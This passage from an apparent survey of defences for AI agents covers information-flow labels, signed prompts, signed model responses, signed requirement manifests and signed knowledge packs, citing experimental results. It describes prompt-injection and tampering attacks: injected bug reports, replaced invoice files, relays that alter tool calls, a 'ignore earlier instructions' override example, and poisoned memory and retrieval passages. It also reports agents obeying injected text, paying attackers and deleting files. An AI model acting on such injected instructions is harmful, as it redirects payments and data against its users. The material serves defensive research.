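FIDES applies this rule in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It became available there as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone can file a report, so the tool that reads reports labels its output untrusted. The developer also marks the file-writing tool as not accepting untrusted data. If an attacker files a report telling the agent to overwrite a settings file, the model may follow the instruction and propose a call to that tool. Ordinary code then compares the labels and either blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

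FIDES can't determine which text led the model to propose a call, so it uses one label for everything the model has read in the current run. This is safe, but it can block legitimate calls. If the agent reads Northgate's signed invoice and then an unsigned page about delivery times, FIDES treats the whole run as untrusted and blocks the payment. Microsoft lists this as a limitation.

By default, FIDES reduces the problem with the split design described earlier. The main model sees only a reference to untrusted text, and the second model's answers about that text are also untrusted. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes another refinement for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. A tool can label individual fields of its result, so it could mark an invoice's account number as trusted and a free-text comment in the same result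 as untrusted.

### Where the first label comes from

Propagation can only preserve labels that something else has assigned. In FIDES, the developer of each tool writes the first label by hand, and the system treats output from an unlabeled tool as trusted. If a developer forgot to label the tool that fetches web pages, any page could set an account number. Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse this default.

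GitHub's MCP server can now supply labels itself. According to Microsoft, it labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is a sensible approximation, since fewer people can write to a private repository. But the label is based on where the text is stored, not who wrote it. If an employee saves an attacker's invoice in a private repository, the agent will treat the account number on it as trusted.

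Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, make the broader criticism that defences which divide work between several models assume the system can already tell trusted from untrusted content. They found that this assumption fails in WebMCP, a draft W3C proposal that lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent. A shop's own code and its advertising and analytics scripts all run under the same origin, and WebMCP does not record which of them registered a tool. An advertising script could therefore replace the shop's payment tool with its own.

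Their modified browser gives a credential to each script that registers a tool, and only a script with that credential can change or remove the tool. This reduced the success rate of attempts to overwrite or remove another script's tools from 100% to 0%. But a malicious script also gets a valid credential for any tool it registers itself. Like a key that a verifier stores on first use, the credential shows only that the same holder is still using it, not who the holder is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their trust labels therefore can't distinguish the shop's script from the advertiser's.

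A verified signature can provide the missing identity, as long as the trust list already connects the key to Northgate. The tool that reads a page first labels everything untrusted. If the signature check succeeds, the verifier replaces that label with the name of the key that signed the content. The label is then a set of sources instead of a single word, and a combined value gets the union of the sets:

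sources(total) = {Northgate billing key} ∪ {unsigned page}

Before a payment, the code checks each argument *v* against the sources that may set that parameter:

sources(*v*) ⊆ permitted(parameter)

In the trust list described earlier, the billing key could set an amount, but only the finance key could set Northgate's account number. An account number copied from an invoice correctly signed with the billing key would therefore fail the check. Two labels, trusted and untrusted, can't express this distinction, because once the verifier marks the invoice trusted, any value in it can fill any parameter.

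### What correct labels guarantee

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation updates it. The paper's main theorem establishes a form of *noninterference*. If two runs of a program start with the same trusted data but different untrusted data, the untrusted data cannot change any result that still has a trusted label. For example, if the account number in a payment order has a trusted label, nothing an attacker wrote on an unsigned page could have altered it.

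A language model's answers are partly random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the possible results instead of two single runs. It also has to allow for runs that produce no result. An attacker's page can't change the trusted account number, but it might make the program run forever or hit a policy check that stops it. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each trusted result with the two versions of the untrusted data. The theorem requires a third set of probabilities, ω, that is at least as high for every result:

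μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω, where the probabilities in ω add up to at most 1

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and the untrusted data has no effect. If the program fails to finish 10% of the time with one version and 20% with the other, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 15%, the average of the two failure rates.

This guarantee requires labels on the program's choices as well as its data. LLMbda keeps a label called *pc* for the data that influenced which instruction runs next. If text on a web page determines whether the program takes a branch, every value computed in that branch is untrusted.

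Garby and colleagues found a small omission in CaMeL, the earlier split design, which updates a variable's label only in the branch the program takes. An attacker can also convey information by making the program skip a branch, which leaves a variable with its old value and label. In their example, this reveals whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold. The same gap could let a web page influence a value without the value being labelled untrusted.

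The proofs are about the actual program that runs the agent, and they were checked in Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs. This rules out many mistakes in label tracking. The theorem still depends on the developer labeling each source correctly and putting a check in front of each sensitive tool. It can't detect a wrong key for Northgate in the trust list.

### Endorsing a file before reading it

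Strict labels would block many payments the user wants. LLMbda therefore lets a program endorse a value, or raise its integrity label, with an explicit instruction:

new label = *pc* ⊔ ⟨requested integrity, old secrecy⟩

The angle brackets combine separate integrity and secrecy labels. The instruction changes the integrity label and keeps the secrecy label, so trusting a value doesn't make it public. The result is then joined with *pc*. If untrusted data influenced whether the program reached the instruction, *pc* is untrusted, and so is the value after endorsement.

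Suppose the program endorses an account number only if the page contains the words "verified supplier". An attacker who controls the page can add those words, but the endorsement has no effect because the page determined whether it ran. Endorsements in code that the model writes after reading the page also have no effect, because LLMbda runs that code with the label of the whole conversation. An endorsement therefore works only if the page could not influence the decision to make it, which agrees with the earlier argument for settling the trust list before the task starts.

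This rule also creates a problem for signature checks. The answer from Verify depends on the untrusted bytes of the invoice, so it is untrusted too. If the program branches on that answer and then tries to endorse the invoice, the endorsement fails. The plan can avoid this by endorsing the accept-or-reject answer before branching on it. An attacker can turn "accept" into "reject" by damaging the invoice, but would have to forge a signature to turn "reject" into "accept". Alternatively, the tool that reads the file can run the verifier itself and assign the right label before the program receives the data.

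Garby and colleagues use a similar argument for endorsing short answers, such as which of a few categories an email belongs to. An attacker who controls a choice among *n* options can convey at most log₂ *n* bits. The argument is reasonable when every category has harmless consequences. It wouldn't justify endorsing an eight-digit account number, because the attacker needs only one of the 10⁸ possible values (about 27 bits).

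LLMbda was tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The file-reading tool's output is untrusted, but the payment tool requires a trusted recipient. In three of the 16 tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and act on its contents. The agent first practises on invented data, in which every file contains the same placeholder text. It then writes its final program, including any endorsements, before it opens a real file. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the program can endorse that file's contents on the authority of the request.

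The experiment combined each task with nine attacks and ran every combination three times on each of three models. Attacks succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 runs. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call or a file that the plan would never include, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations, with 423 runs, are a better test of the labels.

In both successful attacks, which were on GPT-5.2, the user asked the same thing, that the agent pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program had already endorsed whatever the file would contain, so it paid the attacker.

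Without endorsement, the agent could not have made that payment. The researchers also tested removing endorsement from the other two models, where no attack had succeeded even with it. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% on MiMo-v2.5. The margins of error are 20 points or more, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Some loss is inevitable, though, because an agent that can't endorse a file can't pay a bill contained in it.

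Garby and colleagues think information-flow control cannot handle the replaced file. In their view, the agent would have to judge whether the text looked suspicious, or the system would have to refuse every untrusted file. Signatures provide another option, which they did not test. The plan could endorse the file only if the expected company had signed it.

Their theorems do not guarantee the integrity of the endorsed value, because endorsement deliberately suspends that guarantee. The second theorem proves only that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets. A careless model could also endorse too much. The proof therefore doesn't cover the decision about which author to believe.

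### Signatures on an agent's own notes

Signing an agent's notes doesn't stop an attacker's text from reaching a later task through them. Suppose the agent summarises a web page that falsely gives Northgate's account as 9920-5518, and signs the note with its own key. The signature will later verify because the agent did write the note, but it doesn't show that the account number came from the attacker.

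Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, address this by storing links between memory entries as well as signatures. Each link leads from a source to a new entry, and has a weight that estimates how much the source influenced the new text. A link is *strong* if its weight is above a threshold, τ. Their theorem, Untrusted-Path Persistence, covers a chain of entries *e*₀ → *e*₁ → … → *e*ₖ:

if *e*₀ is external and every weight *w*ᵢ > τ, then *e*ₖ is untrusted

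The system refuses any sensitive action that relies on *e*ₖ, no matter how many valid signatures the chain contains.

The theorem follows from the way each strong link passes on the untrusted label. Estimating the links' weights is much harder. The system can treat all sources alike, ask a second language model to estimate the weights, or inspect the attention values inside the main model. If it underestimates the weight of any link, the theorem no longer applies.

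Long chains make such errors more likely. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each rewriting reduces the next link's weight by 30%, so the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the system would treat this link as weak and lose the warning. Ouyang and Hou therefore recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of this length. Maloyan and Namiot's rule for memory needs no such estimate because it counts every source, but it requires many more approvals.

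Ouyang and Hou compared the full system with a version that checked only signatures and the log of entries. The table gives the result for each attack.

| Test | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted entry that a later query triggers | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Planted record of false past experience | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
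| Attacker's text that the agent summarises and signs | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| Six banking cases from AgentDojo | 6 of 6 succeed | 6 of 6 succeed | 0 of 6 succeed |

The first three tests used scripted attacks and no live model, so they show that the rule works when the links are right. The banking cases used a live model, but it was deliberately set to obey text in tool results. With the default setting and no defence, only one of the six attacks succeeded. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the gap in signatures than of how often attackers would exploit it. No attacker in the tests adapted to the system.

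### Tying one field of a payment to one source value

Several programs may handle a payment between the agent's proposal and the bank. Each of them could sign its output and still pass on the wrong account number. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, consider an *adapter*, a program that converts the agent's request into the format another system needs. If the adapter signs the converted payment order, the signature proves that the adapter produced it. They list six facts that it leaves unproved:

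- The adapter had authority to act at this stage.
- The request began with an accepted source of authority.
- A field in the original request and a field in the new order refer to the same value.
- Any change of destination follows an approved conversion.
- Permission to use an outside value applies to this value and this task.
- The permit for the payment is still current and nobody has used it before.

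In one example, a policy check approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9", and an adapter must then look up the merchant's bank account. A compromised adapter enters the attacker's account instead and signs the order. The signature is valid, and the payment tool is still the approved one. Even a permit tied to the exact order doesn't help if the system issues it after the adapter has changed the account.

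CONTINUITY therefore requires a separate signed record, *w*, from a trusted directory. For the value before conversion, *v*ᵢₙ, and the value after it, *v*ₒᵤₜ, the verifier checks:

*M*(*v*ᵢₙ, *v*ₒᵤₜ, *w*) = true

The record ties "merchant 9" to its bank account for this task and for a limited time. The adapter can't create such a record itself.

A second check applies when an outside document supplies the value. A *typed release* is a signed permission for one value from one source to fill one field. For invoice 2041, it would contain hashes of the source and of 4471-0093, the name of the payee field, the payment tool, the task and an expiry date. The check fails if the agent takes another number from the invoice or puts the right number in a different field. This is stricter than ROPE's method of searching the invoice for a matching number. But a person or program still has to issue the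 release, and Northgate's signature could be a reason to issue it.

Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in each of four areas of use, with 20 variations of each, or 2,560 attacks in total. In every case, they assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. CONTINUITY prevented all harmful actions, completed all 700 harmless tasks, and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for review. The strongest of the incomplete systems they compared it with allowed harm in 65.6% of the attacks. The whole process typically took about 7 milliseconds.

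The two researchers, who founded the company ZAST.AI, wrote both the faults and the checks. They describe the results as a test of whether the program follows its specification, not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. They also don't claim that a trusted source or directory gives true information. Every check will still pass if the directory lists the wrong account for merchant 9.

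### Signed prompts and workflows

A different approach is to sign the agent's instructions and tool calls. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) have the agent sign each prompt along with its policy and a reference to the prompt it came from. If the user asks for an analysis of quarterly sales, the agent might derive a second prompt to search a particular report. The second prompt contains the first one's signature and the user's original words, so a verifier can trace it back to the user.

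They also protect the record of what has happened in a session. After each tool call, the system computes a running hash from the previous hash, the signature on the call and the result:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

In *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), the agent signs the arguments and policy for each tool call. The tool checks them before it acts, then signs its result for the agent to check.

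Both papers prove theorems about how policies combine. A policy includes a set of allowed resources, *A*, and a set of denied resources, *D*. When two policies apply, the combined policy is:

*A*′ = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*′ = *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂

The intersection of two policies' allowed resources can't contain a resource that either policy left out, and the union of their denials can't lose a denial. A derived prompt therefore never has more permissions than its parent, and a resource denied at the start stays denied. Another theorem limits the length of a chain of prompts, and it holds because the verifier rejects longer chains. If the user has banned reading a password file, no sequence of prompts can remove that ban, even when an injected instruction orders the agent to read the file.

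These proofs do much less to protect the invoice. Suppose an attacker has changed the account number on the page to 9920-5518. The tool that fetches the page signs an accurate copy of what the server sent, and the running hash records it correctly. The hash will reveal any later edit to the record, but not the attacker's change, which was made before the page was fetched. The agent then signs a payment of €1,840 to that account. If the policy allows payments of this size, every signature is valid and every theorem still holds.

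The policy could list the permitted account numbers, but then, as with NCS, somebody would have to know Northgate's number in advance. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their signatures don't check intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They also name writing complete and correct policies as the main limitation.

This gap affects how to read their reported success rates. The paper on prompts reports 100% detection and no false alarms across six categories of attack, which it calls exhaustive. It gives one representative attack for each:

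| Category | Representative attack |
|---|---|
| Injection | An order to ignore earlier instructions and search for passwords |
| Obfuscation | The name of a password file split into pieces |
| Semantic drift | A request for credentials phrased as "auth files" |
| Context poisoning | A false record that the user is an administrator |
| Tool chaining | A search, a file listing and then a read of a password file |
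| Replay | A signed prompt reused from an old session |

None of these changes a value inside a permitted action, so the list is incomplete for an agent that pays invoices. The defence against semantic drift also relies on a model's score of how far a prompt has moved from the user's request, which the theorems don't cover. The full details of the evaluation are due in appendices after the paper is accepted.

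In a larger evaluation, of authenticated workflows, Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system caught every violation and raised no false alarms in 174 test cases. The cases cover nine of the ten risks on a widely used list from OWASP, a software security organisation, and vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas browser and GitHub's MCP server. The guarantee behind the result applies to calls that lack a valid signature or break a policy. A permitted payment to the wrong account does neither, so it would not count as a missed violation.

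Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security and helped develop the platform the signed prompts run on, so neither evaluation is independent. The theorems about permissions don't depend on who ran the tests, but the claim of complete detection needs outside testing with attacks that stay within the policy.

### Confirmation by the user instead of a signature

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's memory without needing the author to sign anything. The system treats only what the user typed or confirmed as trusted. The main model can't read outside content in memory until someone approves it, and receives a reference instead. When the model tries to use the content in a sensitive tool, a confirmation window shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

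Their first theorem, Action Integrity, concerns the arguments of sensitive tools. Each must be a value the user typed or one the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. If the user has confirmed only 4471-0093 for payments, the agent can't pay 9920-5518 without another confirmation. The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted content:

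DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the full record of what the window displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is the agent's behaviour. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only by changing something the window displays. The researchers checked both theorems in Lean for a single user.

These are strong guarantees about where a value came from, but they treat every confirmation as correct. A user who has never seen Northgate's account number may well confirm the attacker's. A signature from Northgate would be better evidence in this case, but PerMIT also works for suppliers who sign nothing.

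A confirmation in PerMIT is also less specific than a typed release because it doesn't record the task, the purpose, the time or the other arguments of the call. Suppose the user confirms Harrow Freight's account number for an €85 delivery bill. If the user has also confirmed €1,840 as an amount for the payment tool, the agent could later send Northgate's €1,840 to Harrow without asking again. Each value has a valid confirmation, although the user never approved the combination. Maloyan and Namiot's approvals prevent this because each one covers a single complete action.

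A language model can replace the person at the confirmation window. Jiang and colleagues tried this on Trojan Hippo, a test in which an attacker plants text in memory to take effect in a later session, and observed no successful attacks. With signature verification, the window could also accept a value automatically when a permitted author had signed it for that field, and require the user to confirm the rest. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested this combination.

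PerMIT can also share confirmations between users. Once enough users confirm an entry for a particular tool, others can use that entry without being asked to confirm it. If a supplier doesn't sign its data, for example, a user could rely on other customers who recognised its account number. But an attacker with many identities could confirm a false number. The protection therefore depends on how many identities the attacker can obtain and how carefully honest users check. In trials with up to 90 automated agents, none of the directly injected entries the researchers tested gained shared approval.

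## Controlled experiments with signature checks

A proof can show that a check rejects forged data, but it can't show how often agents come to harm without the check or how many legitimate tasks they fail because of it. Four studies from 2026 measured some of these effects, using signatures on a model's tool calls, requirements passed between agents, packs of documents for an offline device, and entries in an agent's memory. None used signed web pages by outside authors, so their results apply to Northgate's invoice only by analogy.

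### Tool calls rewritten on the way to the agent

Many people connect their agent to a language model through a relay, a service that forwards requests to a model provider, often at a lower price. HTTPS protects the connection on each side of the relay, but the relay decrypts every message and could change it. *Rewriting the Response Path* tests a dishonest relay that changes one field in the model's answer, such as an argument of a tool call, and then has the same model reword the surrounding text to match.

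In one test, the coding agent Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The relay replaced a function that makes untrusted text safe to display with one that only labels the text as safe, so an attacker could run a script on the finished site. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. Across 60 runs (12 Django bugs on each of five models), the patches failed a hidden security test 69.0% of the time when the relay altered them and 10.5% of the time when it did not.

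Looking for suspicious content did little to stop this. On a set of programming problems, a filter for statistically unusual text caught 30% of the altered answers, and a policy checker caught none, because the substituted code was valid and plausible.

The proposed defence, sign-c, adds one program at the provider that signs each answer and another beside the agent that checks it before the agent acts. On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, the relay's attack succeeded in 74.6% of cases with no defence and in none with sign-c. The agent completed 87.2% of tasks with neither attack nor defence, and 80.9% with sign-c. These figures come from single runs, so part of the six-point difference may be due to chance.

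CaMeL, the split design described earlier, completed 37.9% of tasks and let the attack succeed in 50.1% of cases after the researchers adapted the attack to the code that CaMeL runs. CaMeL assumes that the plan it receives came from the model, so the attack's success was predictable and isn't really a failure of CaMeL. The attack's success rate of zero against sign-c was also predictable, because a relay without the signing key can't sign its changes. The experiment is more informative about how much harm the relay does without signatures, and about whether the check rejects honest answers.

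### Choosing what to sign

Because honest relays reformat messages, sign-c signs the standard form described earlier instead of the raw bytes. This form contains the tool calls in order, with the identifier, name and arguments of each, and the stated reason the model stopped writing. The signature stays valid if a relay moves the amount in a payment order in front of the payee, since this doesn't change the standard form, but the check fails if the relay changes even one digit of the account number.

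The researchers tested signature checks on 439 pairs of genuine and altered answers to programming problems, varying how much of each answer the signature covered. When the signature left out the field the agent acts on, the check detected no attacks. When it covered both that field and the model's prose, the check rejected every answer that an honest relay had reformatted. A signature over the raw bytes failed if a relay reordered even one field. Of the options they tried, only a signature over the standard form detected every alteration and accepted every honest answer.

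The check also accepted all 694 untampered answers in the AgentDojo runs, but the honest relay in these tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. The researchers did not test the reassembly of streamed answers, which they say the standard form must also survive, or relays that convert answers between providers' formats.

Since the prose is unsigned, a dishonest relay could tell the user that a payment failed, and the user might then order it again. Some agents run code found in the free text of an answer, so the standard form for those agents would have to include that text.

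Northgate would face a similar choice if its web host reformatted its invoices. Northgate could sign only the invoice number, payee and amount in a standard form, and the signature would remain valid if the layout changed. The verifier would then have to stop the agent from using any other value on the page in a write.

### What signing adds to an explicit list

Signed text is usually also well organised, so researchers can easily mistake a benefit of the organisation for a benefit of the signature. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Signed but Not Safe*, to separate the two effects. In their system, one agent reads the user's request and passes on its requirements. Two worker agents each propose part of the answer, and another agent combines the proposals into a decision.

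Each invented task has three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements. One requirement reads "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0". An attacker who controls the relay between the agents changes it to say that 'vendor_vpn' should ideally be 0, but that this is only advisory.

The researchers compared five ways of passing on the requirements. In the first two, the first agent wrote them as free text or as a JSON list. In the third, it wrote a JSON list and a second language model checked the decision against it. In the last two, the first agent wrote a *manifest* that gave each requirement as an exact quotation from the request together with a logical formula, and ordinary code tested the decision against the formulas. The manifest was signed in only one of these two versions.

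The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke at least one of the user's requirements. Each figure comes from 48 tasks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Form of the requirements | No attack | Relay summarises | Relay alters a requirement | False tool result reaches a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| JSON list | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% |
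| JSON list, checked by a model | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsigned manifest, checked by code | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% |
| Signed manifest, checked by code | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 14.6% |

Without an attack, the JSON list was only slightly better than free text. The large improvement came from writing each requirement in a form that code could check, and then checking it. The code mostly stopped the system from acting on bad decisions and did not make the agents' decisions much better. The system carried out a correct decision in 43.8% of tasks with the JSON list and 47.9% with the unsigned manifest.

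Signing made a difference only when the relay altered a requirement. Without a signature, the code enforced the attacker's version of the rule in 79.2% of cases. With one, the system detected the change and stopped, so it did no harm but also completed none of these tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that the absence of harm with signing follows from how signatures work and is not an experimental finding. The evidence for signing is therefore how often the attack succeeded without it.

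Signing the manifest did not help when one worker received a tool result containing a false statement that the user had revised a requirement. The manifest was genuine, but the worker could still act on the false statement. Checking the final decision against the manifest caught most of the damage, whether or not the manifest was signed.

The summarising relay was a language model instructed to shorten the text to at most 120 words and keep its format. Only 2.1% of the signed manifests then failed the signature check, so the relay passed on nearly all of them with their content unchanged, which made this a mild test. A relay that shortened the manifest would break its signature every time, and the system would stop even if the summary was accurate.

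### Which predictions held

Chen and colleagues fixed their predictions before running the experiment. With Qwen3-8B, the data supported three of them:

- Under the three kinds of attack they tested, signed manifests led to fewer broken requirements than JSON lists (9.0% against 69.4%).
- Code caught more bad decisions than a language model with the same information (78.7% against 59.0% of 61 decisions).
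- Signing reduced the harm when the relay altered a requirement.

The fourth prediction was that, when there was no attack, signing would change the share of correctly completed tasks by no more than five percentage points. The signed version's share was 4.2 points lower, but the margin of error ran from 4.2 points higher to 12.5 points lower, so the experiment neither confirmed the prediction nor showed a real decrease. The results did meet the five-point criterion on a second model, gemma-4-12b, and for all three models combined.

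Results for explicit lists also differed with the other two models, which did better with a JSON list than with signed manifests when there was no attacker. With the list, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8% of tasks and gemma-4-12b in 8.3%. With signed manifests, they did so in 11.1% and 16.7%, because the first agent sometimes wrote a wrong formula and the code enforced it. Correctly completed tasks fell from 97.2% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because the agent often failed to produce a usable manifest, and from 91.7% to 77.8% for gemma-4-12b.

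When the relay altered a requirement, these models were as vulnerable as Qwen3-8B. They followed the altered version in 83.3% and 100% of tasks with a JSON list, but in none with a signed manifest. So for models that already keep to their instructions, the reason to use this design is that it protects against tampering. The invoice avoids part of the overhead because Northgate's billing software can write the payment fields itself, so no model has to extract them before signing.

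The experiment used an HMAC with one shared key instead of true signatures. Chen and colleagues later re-signed all 832 stored manifests with separate keys for each run and repeated the checks, which gave the same verdict every time. A bigger limitation is that real requests rarely reduce to three settings and two formulas.

### Missing signatures and old versions

A relay could delete the signature to avoid sign-c. To prevent this, the program beside the agent records whether each provider and model the user has chosen must sign its answers, and with which key. It treats a missing signature as a failure. The relay could redirect the request to another model, but that model's answers would not match the recorded key. It could also refuse to forward anything, which the user would notice.

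The record must not come through the relay. The program can fetch it directly from the provider's domain or, if all the computer's traffic passes through the relay, use a copy that came with the installed software. If the relay's operator also supplies that software, they could include a false key.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) study old versions in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*. They ran a question-answering system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with no network access. The system searches a *knowledge pack*, here a collection of 950 passages, for the text closest to the user's question, and a local language model answers from that text. New packs arrive with a signed list of file hashes.

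The simple verifier in this study accepts a pack if any key in the device's store signed the list and the hashes match. The layered verifier uses only the key the pack names, and that key must be in the store and not revoked. It also requires a higher version number than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future, and compatibility with the device's search software.

| Pack presented to the device | Simple verifier | Layered verifier |
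|---|---|---|
| Valid newer version | Accepts | Accepts |
| Older version | Accepts | Rejects |
| Current version sent again | Accepts | Rejects |
| Expired version | Accepts | Rejects |
| Built for different search software | Accepts | Rejects |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepts | Rejects |
| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current key | Accepts | Rejects |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejects | Rejects |
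| Passage changed after signing | Rejects | Rejects |
| Search index from another build | Rejects | Rejects |
| False passages, valid signature | Accepts | Accepts |

The test includes an attack in which a pack is signed with a revoked key but names the current one, because a mistake in the first version of the layered verifier let such a pack pass both the signature and revocation checks. That version tried every key in the store when it checked the signature, but checked revocation only for the key named in the pack. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the error when they reviewed the code, corrected it, and repeated the tests. An invoice verifier could easily contain the same error and still work on every genuine invoice.

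These tests show that the verifiers follow their rules, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. The layered verifier needs an accurate clock and a stored version number that an attacker can't reset. It also can't detect that someone is withholding a newer pack, just as a verifier with only version 2 of Northgate's invoice can't detect that version 3 exists.

### When a zero is not a success rate

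In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) studied agents that read instructions from their own memory and can delete files. An attacker can write to that memory but has no signing key. A program outside the model, the *reference monitor*, checks each record before the model sees it and each deletion before it happens. In 750 trials with forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, the monitor rejected every record, so no deletions followed.

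The 750 attack trials ended at the signature check, before any model ran, so the result would have been the same with any model and doesn't measure a model's ability to resist attacks. Leong calls the result a test that the program works correctly, not an estimate of how it would fare against an attacker who adapts.

The rates for models without the monitor come from other experiments and depend heavily on the set-up, so no single figure can be compared with the monitor's zero rate. One forged record with a claim of high priority led GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro to call the deletion tool in every trial. Without that claim, the same record led them to do so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. With 50 different wordings on 29 model services, the average rate was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which deletion calls counted as harmful.

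A closer comparison tested 37 models in multi-turn conversations. The average deletion rate fell from 45.2% to 2.5% when a notice replaced unsigned content before it reached the model. This measures how models behave without the attacker's text, but the test only simulated a signature check and covered only four scenarios.

In the revised version of the study, dated 20 October 2026, Leong withdraws the first version's interpretation of its main results. Leong has released no code or data with the revision, so nobody else can rerun the tests yet.

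### The cost of checking

The cryptography takes very little time. All of sign-c's steps added 2.97 milliseconds, or about 0.017%, to a typical model call of 17.8 seconds. Signing took 1.96 milliseconds, verification took 0.59, and encryption took the rest. On the Raspberry Pi, the simple verifier took 4.53 milliseconds and the layered one took 4.55, so the additional protection against old versions and revoked keys added only 0.02 milliseconds. The same device needed about 22 seconds to answer one question with a mid-sized model.

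These timings don't include any network requests. The Raspberry Pi was offline, and sign-c's checks used keys that were already in place. A verifier that fetches Northgate's key directory or its list of current invoices just before a payment would have to wait for the reply, usually for longer than the signature check takes.

Lost work is the more serious drawback. When a relay altered the signed manifests of Chen and colleagues, the system was right to stop, but the user got no result. If a signature covers too much, the agent also rejects legitimate text. The manifests also made the agents' prompts longer. With Qwen3-8B, the signed version used 25% more text on average than the JSON list, although much of the increase came from retries after failed checks and from an additional language model that ran only for comparison.

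### False content with a valid signature

The last pack in the Raspberry Pi test contained false passages, but it had a current signature from the right publisher, and its version number, dates and format were correct. To make it, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the system had answered correctly and wrote five short passages for each. Every passage repeated the question and asserted a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the new pack. Both verifiers accepted it.

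The system gives the model the three passages that best match each question. On average, 2.9 of the three were now false. The model, which had previously answered all 30 questions correctly, now gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and gave a different wrong answer to one.

Checks on the content didn't help much. The system can decline a question if no passage resembles it closely enough, but the false passages repeated the question, so they scored well above the threshold. Another check tests whether the passages support the answer, and the researchers had written the false ones to do so. Together with a search for the answer's exact words, this check stopped only one of the 14 planted answers.

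The setup favoured the attacker, who knew the questions in advance and could fill about 14% of the new pack with false passages. The passages also followed a template that a careful editor might notice. But nothing suggests that a stricter signature check would have helped. An invoice verifier has the same problem if someone has altered Northgate's billing database.

A pack can mislead the search even if all its text is true. Search software represents each passage as a *vector*, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together, and a publisher can include these vectors so the device doesn't have to compute them. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), also by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, points out that the signature doesn't show whether a vector matches its text. A dishonest publisher could give a passage a vector that brings it up for unrelated questions. The device could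 recompute the vectors from the text, but this took 28.8 minutes for 950 passages on the Raspberry Pi.

Chen and colleagues tested a related attack, in which false text reaches the agent that writes the manifest. They added one line to the user's request before the agent read it, for example withdrawing a requirement. The share of tasks in which the system broke a requirement despite a signed manifest rose as follows:

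| Model | No attack | One false line before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every harmful case under this attack, the manifest was already wrong when the system signed it. The code required each item to be an exact quotation from the request, but the attacker's line was now part of the request. With manifests written from the correct requirements, Qwen3-8B carried out no harmful decisions in the other conditions. This suggests that most of the remaining risk comes from what goes into the signed text.

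They then designed a check to run before signing. Among other rules, it blocks signing if a sentence in the request contains a word such as "must" and no valid item in the manifest covers that sentence. When they applied it to the recorded runs, it blocked every harmful decision caused by the false line. For the three models, it also blocked 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of the requests without an attack, respectively, though some of those would have ended badly anyway. They describe the result as a best case because they took part of the check's word list from the attacks.

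In Leong's study, the monitor let an agent delete files only within the directory named in a signed permission. It blocked all 83 attempts to delete something elsewhere, including 34 that used a link inside the permitted directory to reach files outside it. But when another party with a valid permission asked for a harmful deletion inside the permitted directory, the agent carried it out in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor could not determine whether the owner wanted the deletion.

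False text can also arrive through a channel the check doesn't cover. Leong assumes an attacker may influence tool results as well as memory. A signature check on memory records alone would not cover an account number that came from a web search.

### A test with signed web pages

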